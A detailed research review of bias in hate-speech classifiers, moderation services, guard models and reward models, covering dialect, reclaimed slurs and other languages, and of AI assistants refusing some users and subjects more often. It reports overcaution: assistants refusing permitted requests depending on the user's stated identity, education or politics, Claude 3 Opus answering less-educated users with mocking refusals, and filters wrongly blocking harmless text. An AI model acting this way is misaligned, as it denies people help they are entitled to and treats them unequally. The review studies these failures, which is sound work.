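Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled the Waseem dataset, but the classifier trained on it still flagged AAE tweets for sexism about twice as often. Choosing more politically aware labellers may not be enough if they don't know the dialect.

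Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the "-a" form of the n-word, to see how much individual words mattered. The ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.2 for the "offensive" label and from 2.2 to 1.3 for the "abusive" label. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from a few words that AAE speakers use more often. Some of it remained, perhaps because the classifiers had also learned to associate more innocuous features of AAE with the negative labels. In one case the gap widened. Among tweets that contained "bitch", the classifier trained on the Founta dataset labeled AAE tweets hateful 2.7 times as often, up from 1.8 times among all tweets.

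These ratios compare how often the classifiers flagged each group's writing, not how often they flagged it wrongly, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule out real differences in how often the two groups wrote something abusive. They also note a possible circularity, since the dialect software may identify AAE partly by the same words the classifiers had learned to flag.

### Reclaimed slurs

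A better test for reclaimed language uses posts whose meaning is clear. For *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,901 short posts, such as "We fought hard for queer rights". They discarded any that fewer than four of five trained annotators classified as intended, along with others built from the same templates. They used the remaining 3,728 to test Perspective, the commercial filter SiftNinja, and two copies of the language model BERT, one trained on the Davidson dataset and one on the Founta dataset.

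| Share of posts classified correctly | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless swearing | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Slurs used hatefully | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Very negative descriptions of a group | 88.6% | 84.3% | 95.7% | 0% |

All four systems got nearly all of the harmless swearing right but most of the reclaimed slurs wrong. Röttger and colleagues infer that the systems rely to some extent on crude rules, such as treating slurs as hateful. Sabadin and colleagues, whose comparison of harmful and harmless look-alikes builds on these posts, suggest that training data also matters, because it contains enough harmless swearing for a classifier to learn from but too few slurs used in solidarity.

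The contrast may also be partly due to what the systems were asked to find. Röttger and colleagues asked them to find hate, and swearing about lost keys may be rude but isn't hateful. Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, trained a similar model on the Founta dataset to find toxic language in general. It wrongly flagged about 65% of the acceptable tweets that contained swear words. Classifiers seem much better at telling swearing from hate than at telling friendly swearing from rudeness.

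The two BERT models have the same design, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the training data from that of the software. The model trained on the Davidson dataset correctly classified 89.5% of the reclaimed uses of the n-word but none of the reclaimed uses of "queer". The model trained on the Founta dataset correctly classified none of the n-word posts but 73.3% of the "queer" posts. There were fewer than 20 posts for each slur, so the exact percentages mean little, but such a large reversal suggests that the training data caused the difference. The Davidson dataset has a separate "offensive" label, which Röttger and colleagues counted as not hateful. From that label, the first model probably learned that the n-word is often not hateful.

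More training can't give a classifier information that is missing from a post, such as whether its author belongs to the group a slur targets. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) turned tweets by non-binary people into 109 templates and inserted different LGBTQ slurs into each. Six gender-queer annotators judged each post twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming the author did not. They rated 15.5% of the posts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second. A classifier that receives only the text must give the same answer in both cases, so for most of these posts it will be wrong in one of them.

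Some posts do reveal that the speaker belongs to the group being described, as in a template that says not all members of the group write code and "some of us" are not very bright. Dorn and colleagues collected 464 posts in which annotators agreed that the wording pointed to a member of the group. The five models did worse on these than on the rest, with a best F1 score of 0.24. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are harmful with the share of harmful posts that the model flags, so it falls sharply when few posts are harmful. It is not the percentage of correct answers, though a news article on the study presented the score as being right less than 24% of the time.

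The published figures imply that only about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful. Perspective flagged roughly 90 of the 464, a false positive rate of about 18%. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, flagged about 280, a false positive rate near 60%. Their F1 scores were both very low, at 0.13 and 0.10, but a moderator would find Perspective much more usable. Both false positive rates are probably higher than users would see in practice, because Dorn and colleagues built the templates from tweets that another classifier had already scored as highly toxic.

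Dorn and colleagues then told three of the models that a member of the group had written the post, and added worked examples with explanations. This helped, but harmless posts still made up 60% to 69% of the members' posts that the models flagged.

### Attempts at repair

Errors on identity words were the easiest to fix, because developers can list the words. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used words such as "gay" harmlessly, until those words were no more common in toxic text than in the rest of the data. On a test set of 77,000 artificial sentences, the probability that the classifier ranked a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages instead lowered the probability to 0.946, so the improvement came from the choice of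 passages and not from extra data. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compares the first version of Perspective with a later one built using these methods, and reports that the bias shrank but did not disappear.

Dialect is harder because it affects grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary. Xia and colleagues used adversarial training to try to stop the classifier from detecting dialect, and therefore from penalising it. They attached a second program that predicts whether a tweet is in AAE from the classifier's internal representation of it. They then adjusted the classifier so that it still predicted the toxicity labels but the second program did no better than chance.

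With the Founta dataset, the share of acceptable AAE tweets wrongly called abusive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, while overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. With the Davidson dataset, the error rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. That is a difference of about two tweets out of 49, which may be chance, but there is no sign of improvement. On a separate collection of AAE tweets, which the researchers assumed to be harmless, the error rate fell from 16.4% to 14.3% with the Founta data and rose slightly with the Davidson data. Longer training removed more dialect information, but accuracy eventually dropped sharply.

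Zhou and colleagues compared several automated methods on the Founta dataset. One trained the classifier to rely less on dialect. Another trained it on only the third of the tweets that were hardest to classify correctly, since it may learn shortcuts from easy ones. The researchers also tried correcting the labels by using GPT-3 to rewrite toxic-labelled AAE tweets in white-aligned English. When a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless, which changed 954 of 8,260 labels.

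| Method | Acceptable AAE tweets wrongly flagged | Black authors' tweets flagged | White authors' tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Relying less on dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Hardest third of tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Training on the hardest tweets reduced errors on AAE but narrowed the gap between Black and white authors only from 5.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Correcting about one in eight of the toxic labels on AAE tweets reduced it to 3.7 points. The gap in the last two columns again measures flags, not errors, so it shows bias only if both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

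The result makes sense because the other methods still train the classifier to reproduce the original labels. If a label wrongly marks a friendly greeting as toxic, training penalizes the classifier for accepting it. Zhou and colleagues still warn against using their own method in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE, and when they checked 50 of the changed labels they agreed with only 84%. They recommend recruiting AAE speakers to label the data, which costs more than an algorithm but addresses the mistake in the labelling itself.

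### Do wrongful flags and missed abuse have the same cause?

Röttger and colleagues found that SiftNinja, which wrongly flagged more than 80% of reclaimed slurs, caught none of the posts that described a group in very negative terms without using a slur. Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-flagging and under-protection both result from judging a message by its vocabulary and surface form instead of by what it does. A system trained to detect certain words will flag them in a joke between friends and miss an attack that doesn't use them. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats". An older sibling planning a surprise present might send that to a 13-year-old, and so might an adult stranger grooming the child. A word-based system can't tell the two messages apart because their words are identical.

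SiftNinja is an especially clear case, but other systems made the same mistakes less severely. Zhou and colleagues tested their models on toxic sentences that contained almost no swear words. None of the models did well, although some of the repaired ones improved. Dorn and colleagues found both errors affecting the same community. The models wrongly flagged many posts by members, yet the three general-purpose models, when given basic instructions, caught only 32% to 64% of the posts that were harmful when written by an outsider.

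Surface form is only one possible explanation for that last result. The models also lacked information, because the basic instructions did not tell them who was speaking. A careful human reader would also make mistakes without knowing that.

The labels may be another common cause. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022), cited by Sabadin and colleagues, found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would learn both errors even if it understood every sentence perfectly. Some under-protection came from having no classifier at all, as was the case at Meta in 2021 for hostile speech in Hebrew.

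Sabadin and colleagues concede that the evidence for the two failures comes largely from different populations. Wrongful flagging is best documented for varieties of English, above all AAE, and under-protection for languages with little training data. The claim that the same people suffer both is therefore mostly inferred from the shared cause, and only one of the five systems the researchers tested supported it. Two of the three researchers also founded Tuteliq, a company that develops software to detect harmful behaviour in conversations, and the third advises it. They disclose this commercial interest and say that they have not tested whether a system based on behaviour would do better.

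The argument convincingly shows how one classifier can make both errors, but not that most under-protection arises this way. Even if the causes differ, a platform can't spare AAE speakers simply by making its classifier less sensitive, because they would also lose protection.

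## Do the filters used to build and guard AI assistants repeat these errors?

The filters mostly do repeat these errors. Developers of AI assistants filter text when they assemble training data, score practice answers, and check users' prompts and the assistant's replies. Researchers have found unequal errors at each of these stages, and some of the errors come from the same kind of biased labels that skewed the platforms' classifiers. It is much less clear how often these errors cause wrongful refusals, because most studies tested a single filter rather than a finished assistant.

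### Filtered training data

The easiest way to filter training data is with a blocklist. C4, a widely used collection of 365 million web pages, excludes every page that contained any word on a list of rude words. The list came from a search engine that had used it to clean up its autocomplete suggestions.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what the list had removed, estimating each page's dialect with the software used in the earlier studies of tweets. The list removed 42% of the pages in AAE and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The researchers also sorted 100,000 removed pages by topic. Only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual, while other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics.

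The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were harmless, including some about same-sex marriage. The list correctly removed most of these pages, but it also left a model with less text about gay people's ordinary lives to learn from.

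Other developers trained a model on unfiltered text and then tried to "detoxify" it. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four such methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on white-aligned English. The strongest setting of another method raised that ratio to nearly 400.

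All four methods relied on comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. Xu and colleagues blame those labels, because a model that learns to avoid whatever labellers called toxic also learns to avoid AAE and the names of minority groups. The platforms' labelling problem therefore also affects the model itself. But GPT-2 only continued the text it received, so the study shows a loss of understanding, not a rise in refusals.

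Many developers have since replaced word-list filters with trained models. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove AAE than white-aligned English. It also measured how much AAE was left in 12 collections of training text. AAE made up 0.007% of the documents in RedPajama, 0.18% in its lightly filtered successor, and 0.0009% in a collection that keeps only highly educational pages.

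Even these numbers are probably too high. Three native speakers of AAE read 1,054 of the texts the software identified as AAE. Among the texts it rated most likely to be AAE, they found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. Dodge and colleagues used the same dialect software, so their 42% may partly reflect pages about hip hop rather than pages by people who speak AAE.

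Adding more of the same text might not help. The native speakers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. The native speakers also considered 28.9% of the AAE texts that C4's blocklist had not removed inappropriate for a model to produce. Deas and colleagues suggest that developers involve AAE speakers in choosing better sources.

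A model that has seen little AAE may misread a harmless request written in it, but Deas and colleagues did not train models to test this. They also couldn't examine the training data of commercial models such as GPT-4o, because the developers keep it secret.

### Reward models

Later in training, developers often score the assistant's practice answers with a reward model, a separate model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The assistant learns to produce the kind of answer that scores well. If the reward model overrates refusals when a prompt is in AAE, the assistant could learn to refuse AAE speakers more often.

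Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then rewrote the prompts and answers in AAE, using rules that AAE speakers had checked, and tested the models again. Accuracy in picking the better answer fell by about 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

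Some of the mistakes involved refusals. One prompt asked where to have a sick dog put down. In mainstream English, a reward model correctly preferred a sympathetic answer that suggested talking to a vet, but in the AAE version it preferred "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." Other mistakes went the opposite way. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, a different reward model preferred a refusal in mainstream English and an answer that gave out the PIN in AAE. AAE can therefore lead to both wrongful refusals and under-protection. These are selected examples, and the 4-point drop covers every kind of preference, so they don't show which error is more common.

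The rewriting may account for some of the drop. In an earlier check, AAE speakers rated the spelling rules about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. In one rewritten answer, the assistant offers to look at blood test results if the user will "uploat" them, and a reward model could reasonably treat that spelling as a typo.

The results were mixed when Mire and colleagues tested the reward models on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets, with an AAE and a mainstream English version in each pair. Six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. In the rewritten data, all 17 had scored mainstream English higher. Tweets are unlike an assistant's answers, so this result doesn't rule out bias in the reward models, but it makes a general bias against AAE hard to establish.

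All 17 reward models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in AAE. Many users may want this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

### Moderation services

Once an assistant is in use, its developer or operator can send prompts and answers to a moderation service, which returns a flag or a score. Proebsting and colleagues tested five of these services on seven datasets: Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, and Claude running a moderation prompt that Anthropic had published. Four of the datasets together contained 543,859 short texts, such as comments and tweets. The other three contained 23,722 longer texts, mostly summaries of films and television episodes.

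The researchers used film ratings instead of labelling the summaries by hand. If a film is suitable for 13-year-olds, a summary of it should be too, so they counted any flag on such a summary as a false positive. They then identified texts about nine groups: men, women, white people, non-white people, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people and disabled people. The groups describe who a text is about, not who wrote it.

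For each group, the researchers calculated a suppression ratio, which is the group's false positive rate divided by the overall rate. A ratio of 1 means the group fares the same as average. Because Perspective and Google return scores instead of flags, their ratio is the median score of the group's acceptable texts divided by the median for all acceptable texts. Every service had at least one group with a ratio above 1.

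| Service | Highest ratio, short texts | Highest ratio, longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christians, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | White people, 2.33 | Non-Christians, 2.35 |
| Claude | White people, 1.97 | Men, 2.96 |
| Google (scores) | Non-Christians, 1.20 | Non-Christians, 3.58 |
| Perspective (scores) | LGBT people, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |

The ratio measures only how uneven the errors are. OpenAI's ratio for men is much higher than Claude's, but OpenAI's service wrongly flagged only about 3% of the longer texts overall, compared with about 8% for Claude. So OpenAI wrongly flagged about 15% of the acceptable longer texts about men, and Claude about 25%. Two of the published figures are inconsistent, because multiplying Claude's overall false positive rate of 60% on short texts by a ratio of 1.97 gives a rate above 100%.

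Ratios were also high for men and white people, so the suppression isn't simply a bias against minorities. The less powerful group generally fared worse on the short texts, except in the comparison by race, but the pattern was mixed on the longer texts. The main exceptions to the suppression were texts about straight people and Christians, which most services flagged no more than other texts, though Google's service gave texts about Christians higher scores. When the researchers accounted for text length and the other groups mentioned, non-Christians were the only group that fared worse on all five services.

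Services were more likely to flag texts about disability as self-harm, texts about non-Christian religions as hate, and texts about sexual orientation, whether gay or straight, as sexual. Some of Google's categories only label topics, though. A high "Health" score on a text about disability may be accurate, and would suppress the text only if an operator had chosen to block health topics.

Different groups also appear in different stories. Films about men may contain more fighting, and 32 of the 50 wrongly flagged longer texts that the researchers examined for Claude contained violence. For a fairer comparison, they used a dataset of short phrases that are identical except for the identity word. OpenAI had trained its service on similar phrases, and its ratio was zero or close to zero for most groups, but still 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people. For those groups, at least,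 the identity word alone caused some of the errors.

### Dialect and image prompts

Proebsting and colleagues did not test dialect, but *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) did, using filters that check requests to image generators. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite each of 4,616 standard American English prompts in five other varieties of English. An open-source filter called NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless standard prompts. The rate rose to 32.4% in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English, didn't change in Indian English, and fell to 8.0% in Jamaican English.

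OpenAI's moderation service made the opposite error, missing most of the harmful prompts in every variety. It caught 30.0% of them in standard English, 26.9% in AAE and 25.4% in Jamaican English, and it flagged almost none of the harmless prompts in any variety. An operator who switched from NSFW-T to OpenAI's service would spare AAE speakers many wrongful refusals but protect them slightly less than speakers of standard English.

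Kim and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar spelling alone could confuse a filter. They added random typos to the standard prompts until the altered prompts differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, according to a model that compares meanings. The typos barely changed NSFW-T's false positive rate, so the filter was reacting to something more specific than odd spelling.

The cause may not always have been dialect. In one AAE prompt, GPT-5.4 turned "exhausted" into "tired as hell", which adds a mild swear word. The researchers translated the prompts back into standard English and found that their meaning and toxicity had hardly changed, but they didn't have native speakers check the prompts.

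Kim and colleagues also trained their own filters. When they trained only on standard English, the false positive rates for the other varieties differed from the standard English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The gap disappeared when they trained on equal amounts of all six varieties, and it was only about 0.1 points when 1% of the training prompts were in dialect. This is encouraging, because 1% is not much to collect. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the filters may have learned its version of AAE and might do worse with real speakers.

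### What replaces Perspective

Google is retiring Perspective, and platforms are turning to large language models to moderate comments. Many of the possible replacements are guard models or moderation services that developers also use with AI assistants. If a platform and an assistant use the same model, they will share its mistakes.

Unlike Perspective, the newer systems apply a written policy, such as a definition of hate speech, to each text. In principle, an operator could correct a mistake by rewriting the policy instead of retraining the model. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this with reclaimed slurs. It compared four moderation systems (OpenAI's service, Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard) with four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and with Perspective.

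The test used 300 social media posts from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), with 100 for each of three slurs (the n-word, an anti-gay slur and "bitch"). At least five members of the relevant community judged each post. They often disagreed, and Chance and Chang took the majority view. By that measure, about 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses and the rest were derogatory.

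The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for less than that. Across all three slurs, κ ranged from -0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for "bitch" and lowest for the n-word, where Llama 3 was the only model to score above zero, at 0.04. The general-purpose models were not consistently better or worse than the specialised ones. Perspective was among the weakest systems, so most of the candidates did at least as well on this task.

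A program that labeled every post as reclaimed would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service beat that, and only after the researchers gave them extra instructions. The moderation service's result is hard to interpret, because Chance and Chang say it returns scores but also report written explanations from it.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. It is meant to check requests to an assistant, so a bare social media post is an unusual input. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the anti-gay slur at high rates. Those flags were wrong under the developer's own published policy, which covers content that demeans or dehumanises people for traits such as race, because friendly use within a group doesn't do that.

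Part of the disagreement arises because the annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, while the systems did not initially receive that information. Dorn and colleagues had already found that people judge the same post very differently depending on who wrote it. A guard model that flags a slur from an unknown author may be overcautious, but its task is not quite the same as the annotators'.

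### Rewriting the policy

Chance and Chang then told the general-purpose models, which accept written instructions, to assume that the author belonged to the community, and gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, while Llama 3 and a model trained on chatbot conversations got worse. The models' explanations began to repeat words from the definitions, even in explanations of the opposite label. For example, "reclamatory", a word from the new instructions, became the most distinctive term in their explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory.

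ShieldGemma seemed to benefit most when the researchers added a line to its policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the new line lowered the average probability of a violation that ShieldGemma gave to derogatory posts as well, by 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed posts.

Chance and Chang conclude that ShieldGemma became no better at telling reclaimed posts from attacks. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests a slight improvement, but an F1 of 0.64 is still poor, since calling every post reclaimed would give about 0.74. An operator who added the line would wrongly block fewer friendly posts but let through more attacks, much like a platform that raised its deletion threshold.

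The models in this test date from around 2024 and are well behind today's leading assistants. Classifying a slur also differs from refusing a request, because a guard model's flag becomes a refusal only if the operator chooses to block flagged content.

### Newer guard models in other languages

Sabadin and colleagues included three guard models released in 2025 in their comparison of eleven languages: PolyGuard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard. The comparison used harmless texts that resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted it to object to it, and hateful texts that contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults.

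| | Qwen3Guard, small | Qwen3Guard, larger | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: harmless texts flagged | 41% | 26% | 61% |
| English: hateful texts missed | 15% | 9% | 1% |
| Arabic: harmless texts flagged | 43% | 29% | 69% |
| Arabic: hateful texts missed | 50% | 63% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters: harmless texts flagged | 23% | 20% | 57% |
| Hindi in Latin letters: hateful texts missed | 72% | 77% | 40% |

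The small Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs, so newer training had not solved that problem. Reclaimed slurs appeared only in the English tests. These rates are probably higher than ordinary users would see, since the texts were deliberately difficult. The guard models were also built to check requests to an assistant under a broad safety policy, not to look for hate speech.

In nine of the languages, the larger Qwen3Guard ranked a random hateful text above a random harmless one with an average probability of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the small version. In Arabic the probability rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54, barely better than chance. PolyGuard did no better in either language, although its developers had trained it on both. A developer who checked only the average across languages would see a clear improvement without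 noticing that people writing in Arabic or romanized Hindi got almost none of it.

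## Do AI assistants refuse some users and subjects more often than others?

Some assistants do refuse unequally, but the pattern differs between models. Researchers test for this by changing one feature of a request, such as the user's identity, the language or dialect, or the group or government it concerns, and counting the refusals. In recent models, the clearest gaps depend on the subject of the request. There is little evidence that assistants refuse people for writing in African American English (AAE), although dialect bias was among the best-documented problems in platform moderation and still affects some of the filters used with assistants.

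### Who is asking

An assistant usually can't see who is typing, so researchers put a short biography in front of each question. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) varied the imaginary user's education, command of English and country of origin. They gave three models 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all multiple choice, and recorded a refusal whenever a model didn't pick an answer.

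| Model | Refusals with no biography | Refusals for less-educated non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | almost 11% |
| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |

Many of Claude's extra refusals were wrongful, because Claude answered the same questions correctly for other users. It declined one question as outside "the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of its refusals to less-educated users, and in under 1% of its refusals to highly educated users. Some replies imitated broken English. Claude also refused less-educated users from Iran or Russia on topics including nuclear power, anatomy, women's health and the 9/11 attacks.

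GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no gap in refusals between users, but they gave less-educated users significantly more wrong answers on the misconceptions test. A model with no refusal gap can therefore still serve some people badly, and a confident mistake may be worse for a user than a refusal.

Few people introduce themselves before asking a science question. Language models also wrote many of the biographies, which the researchers admit may be caricatures. The risk is more realistic when an assistant has a memory feature, which can carry personal details from one conversation into the next.

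In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests. Most followed an introduction that ChatGPT had written for an imaginary user. Some requests were political, such as "How can we dismantle public healthcare?", and others asked for information that OpenAI's terms restricted. The researchers counted a change of subject as a refusal.

GPT-3.5 refused right-wing requests from conservative users 44% of the time and from liberal users 76% of the time. For left-wing requests, the rates were 68% for conservatives and 40% for liberals. It therefore refused both groups more often when they asked for the other side's arguments. It also seemed to infer users' politics from the American football team they supported, treating fans of teams with conservative followings slightly more like conservatives.

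Li and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 refused requests for restricted information more often when they came from women than from men, and that it refused Asian-American users more often than users from other ethnic groups. These results are weaker, because two sets of biographies for the same racial group could produce significantly different refusal rates for restricted information, so a detail in a biography may matter as much as the identity. The Asian-American biographies always named the country the family had come from, while the Black and white ones sometimes didn't. Some of the requests also deserved a refusal, and for those GPT-3.5's mistake was refusing the other groups less often.

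The refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would have seen, because the researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some trial users and answered for others. This selection makes bias easier to find, but the resulting rates are a poor estimate of how often bias affects users.

Both studies used models that are now obsolete. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer ones with 2,700 user profiles on subjects such as immigration and gun control. Its main results concern the political position of the answers, which is a separate problem from refusal. The newer models still adapted to a user's politics. When a profile called the user liberal, every model with enough data gave more liberal answers, and a conservative profile had the opposite effect. Stated ideology affected the answers far more than race, gender, age or education.

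Some researchers have instead added a persona to the prompt to see how it affects a model's response to a set task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested 15 sociodemographic personas on tasks such as judging whether a text is offensive. On average, models wrongly refused 14.68% of the prompts with a persona, a much higher rate than without one. With the persona "black", some models never refused and others refused 40% of the time.

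*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had models answer a survey about abortion as 627 imaginary people. Llama 3.1 8B was the only model that refused. Over three runs, it refused at least once for 8.1% of the white personas and 75.0% of those whose race was "Other". It also refused more for young, religious and less-educated personas. A researcher who used Llama to simulate public opinion would lose many of the people whose experience of stigma the survey was meant to measure. But the model was playing these people rather than talking to them, so the rates don't show how it would treat real users from the same groups.

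### Dialect and stated race

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared the effects of stating an identity and writing in a dialect. They asked two models to write a one-sentence response to fragments of Wikipedia sentences about race, gender, religion and politics, such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". In three versions of the prompt, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The other versions had no biography and gave the instruction in African American English, Singlish (Singaporean English) or plain standard English.

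Each row of the table covers 2,201 prompts. Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused nothing. Google's Gemma 3 failed to comply 1,743 times, but only 38 of these were hard refusals.

| Version | Soft refusals | Hard refusals | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black biography | 630 | 7 | 28.9% |
| White biography | 440 | 15 | 20.7% |
| Singaporean biography | 408 | 6 | 18.8% |
| AAE instruction | 116 | 3 | 5.4% |
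| Singlish instruction | 16 | 2 | 0.8% |
| Plain instruction | 95 | 5 | 4.5% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect reduces refusals to near zero, but for AAE that holds only in comparison with the prompts that had a biography. The plain instruction is the better comparison because, like the AAE instruction, it came without a biography. Gemma refused 19 more of the 2,201 prompts after the AAE instruction than after the plain one. That difference is too small to show a penalty for AAE, but it certainly doesn't show an advantage.

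Singlish produced far fewer refusals than the plain instruction. But the experiment used only one sentence per dialect, so some other feature of the Singlish sentence may have caused the difference. The researchers checked their sentences against descriptions of each dialect but didn't have native speakers write them. The Wikipedia fragments were also all in standard English. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often models refuse a person who writes a whole request in AAE.

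The finding about stated race is more convincing. The three biographies differed by one word, and Gemma refused the Black user 8.2 percentage points more often than the white user. It also refused the white user 16.2 points more often than a user with no biography, so most of the increase for the Black user came with having a biography at all. The Singaporean user received the fewest refusals of the three, so Gemma didn't refuse every non-white user more often than the white user.

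It is debatable whether most of these replies were refusals. A typical one asked the user to finish the sentence or provide the full prompt, which is a sensible response to half a sentence. But the user had already given the whole prompt, and Gemma often completed the same fragment in another version. The fragments were equally incomplete in every version, so that can't explain why the Black user received so many more of these replies.

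They still count as soft refusals because the user has to write again, but they are mild, since a user who replied "just continue the sentence" might have got an answer. Haq and Saldías attribute them to safety filters that react to racial terms. It seems at least as likely that a biography made Gemma treat the prompt as a message whose sender had forgotten to paste the rest. That would still be unequal treatment if it happened more to Black users, but loosening a safety filter wouldn't fix it.

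Counting only hard refusals also changes which user appears worst off. The white user received 15 hard refusals and the Black user seven. Both numbers are tiny, but an auditor who looked only for phrases such as "I cannot" would have missed nearly all of the disparity and might have reported it in the wrong direction.

None of this rules out dialect bias in assistants. An assistant that relied on a filter like the one Kim and colleagues tested on image requests would make the same errors against AAE. But the model itself may behave differently from the filter, and Haq and Saldías provide no good evidence that Gemma refuses people for using AAE.

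### The language of the request

*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) compared English with Swahili, which more than 100 million people speak. Its 4,900 English prompts combined 50 sentence openings, such as "A ... is known for", with descriptions of people, and Google Translate produced a Swahili version of each. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts, or 3.4%, and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language.

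Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. The paper gives refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person", but these are probably shares of all 169 refusals, mislabelled as rates. Each description had 50 openings, so its refusal rate would have to be a multiple of 2%, whereas the three figures match 30, 20 and 15 refusals out of 169. If so, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 prompts about a "Black person", a rate of 60%.

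Zhang and colleagues call these false refusals because the prompts were neutral and had no hostile purpose, but declining could be reasonable. It is hard to finish a sentence that begins "A Black person tends to" without generalising about Black people, and the researchers themselves classified 43.4% of GPT-5.2's English responses as containing stereotypes. Gemini completed every prompt, which is not obviously better, since 37.9% of its English completions contained stereotypes.

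The refusals may even have slightly reduced English speakers' exposure to stereotypes. On prompts about race, 39.2% of GPT-5.2's English responses contained stereotypes, compared with 51.2% in Swahili. The published statistics imply about 600 such prompts in each language. If the researchers counted refusals as free of stereotypes, the rate among the English prompts that GPT-5.2 answered was about 47%. Roughly two-thirds of the gap would then come from English refusals rather than better answers.

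The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2 reacts to particular English words instead of the meaning of the prompt. That would explain why it refused no Swahili prompts, but bad translation might also explain it. Native speakers found mistakes in grammar, tense and vocabulary throughout the Swahili prompts, including a made-up word for "Sikh". Zhang and colleagues argue that translations that stay close to English should make the two languages look more alike. This is plausible for the general content of an answer, but less so for refusals that depend on recognising one word.

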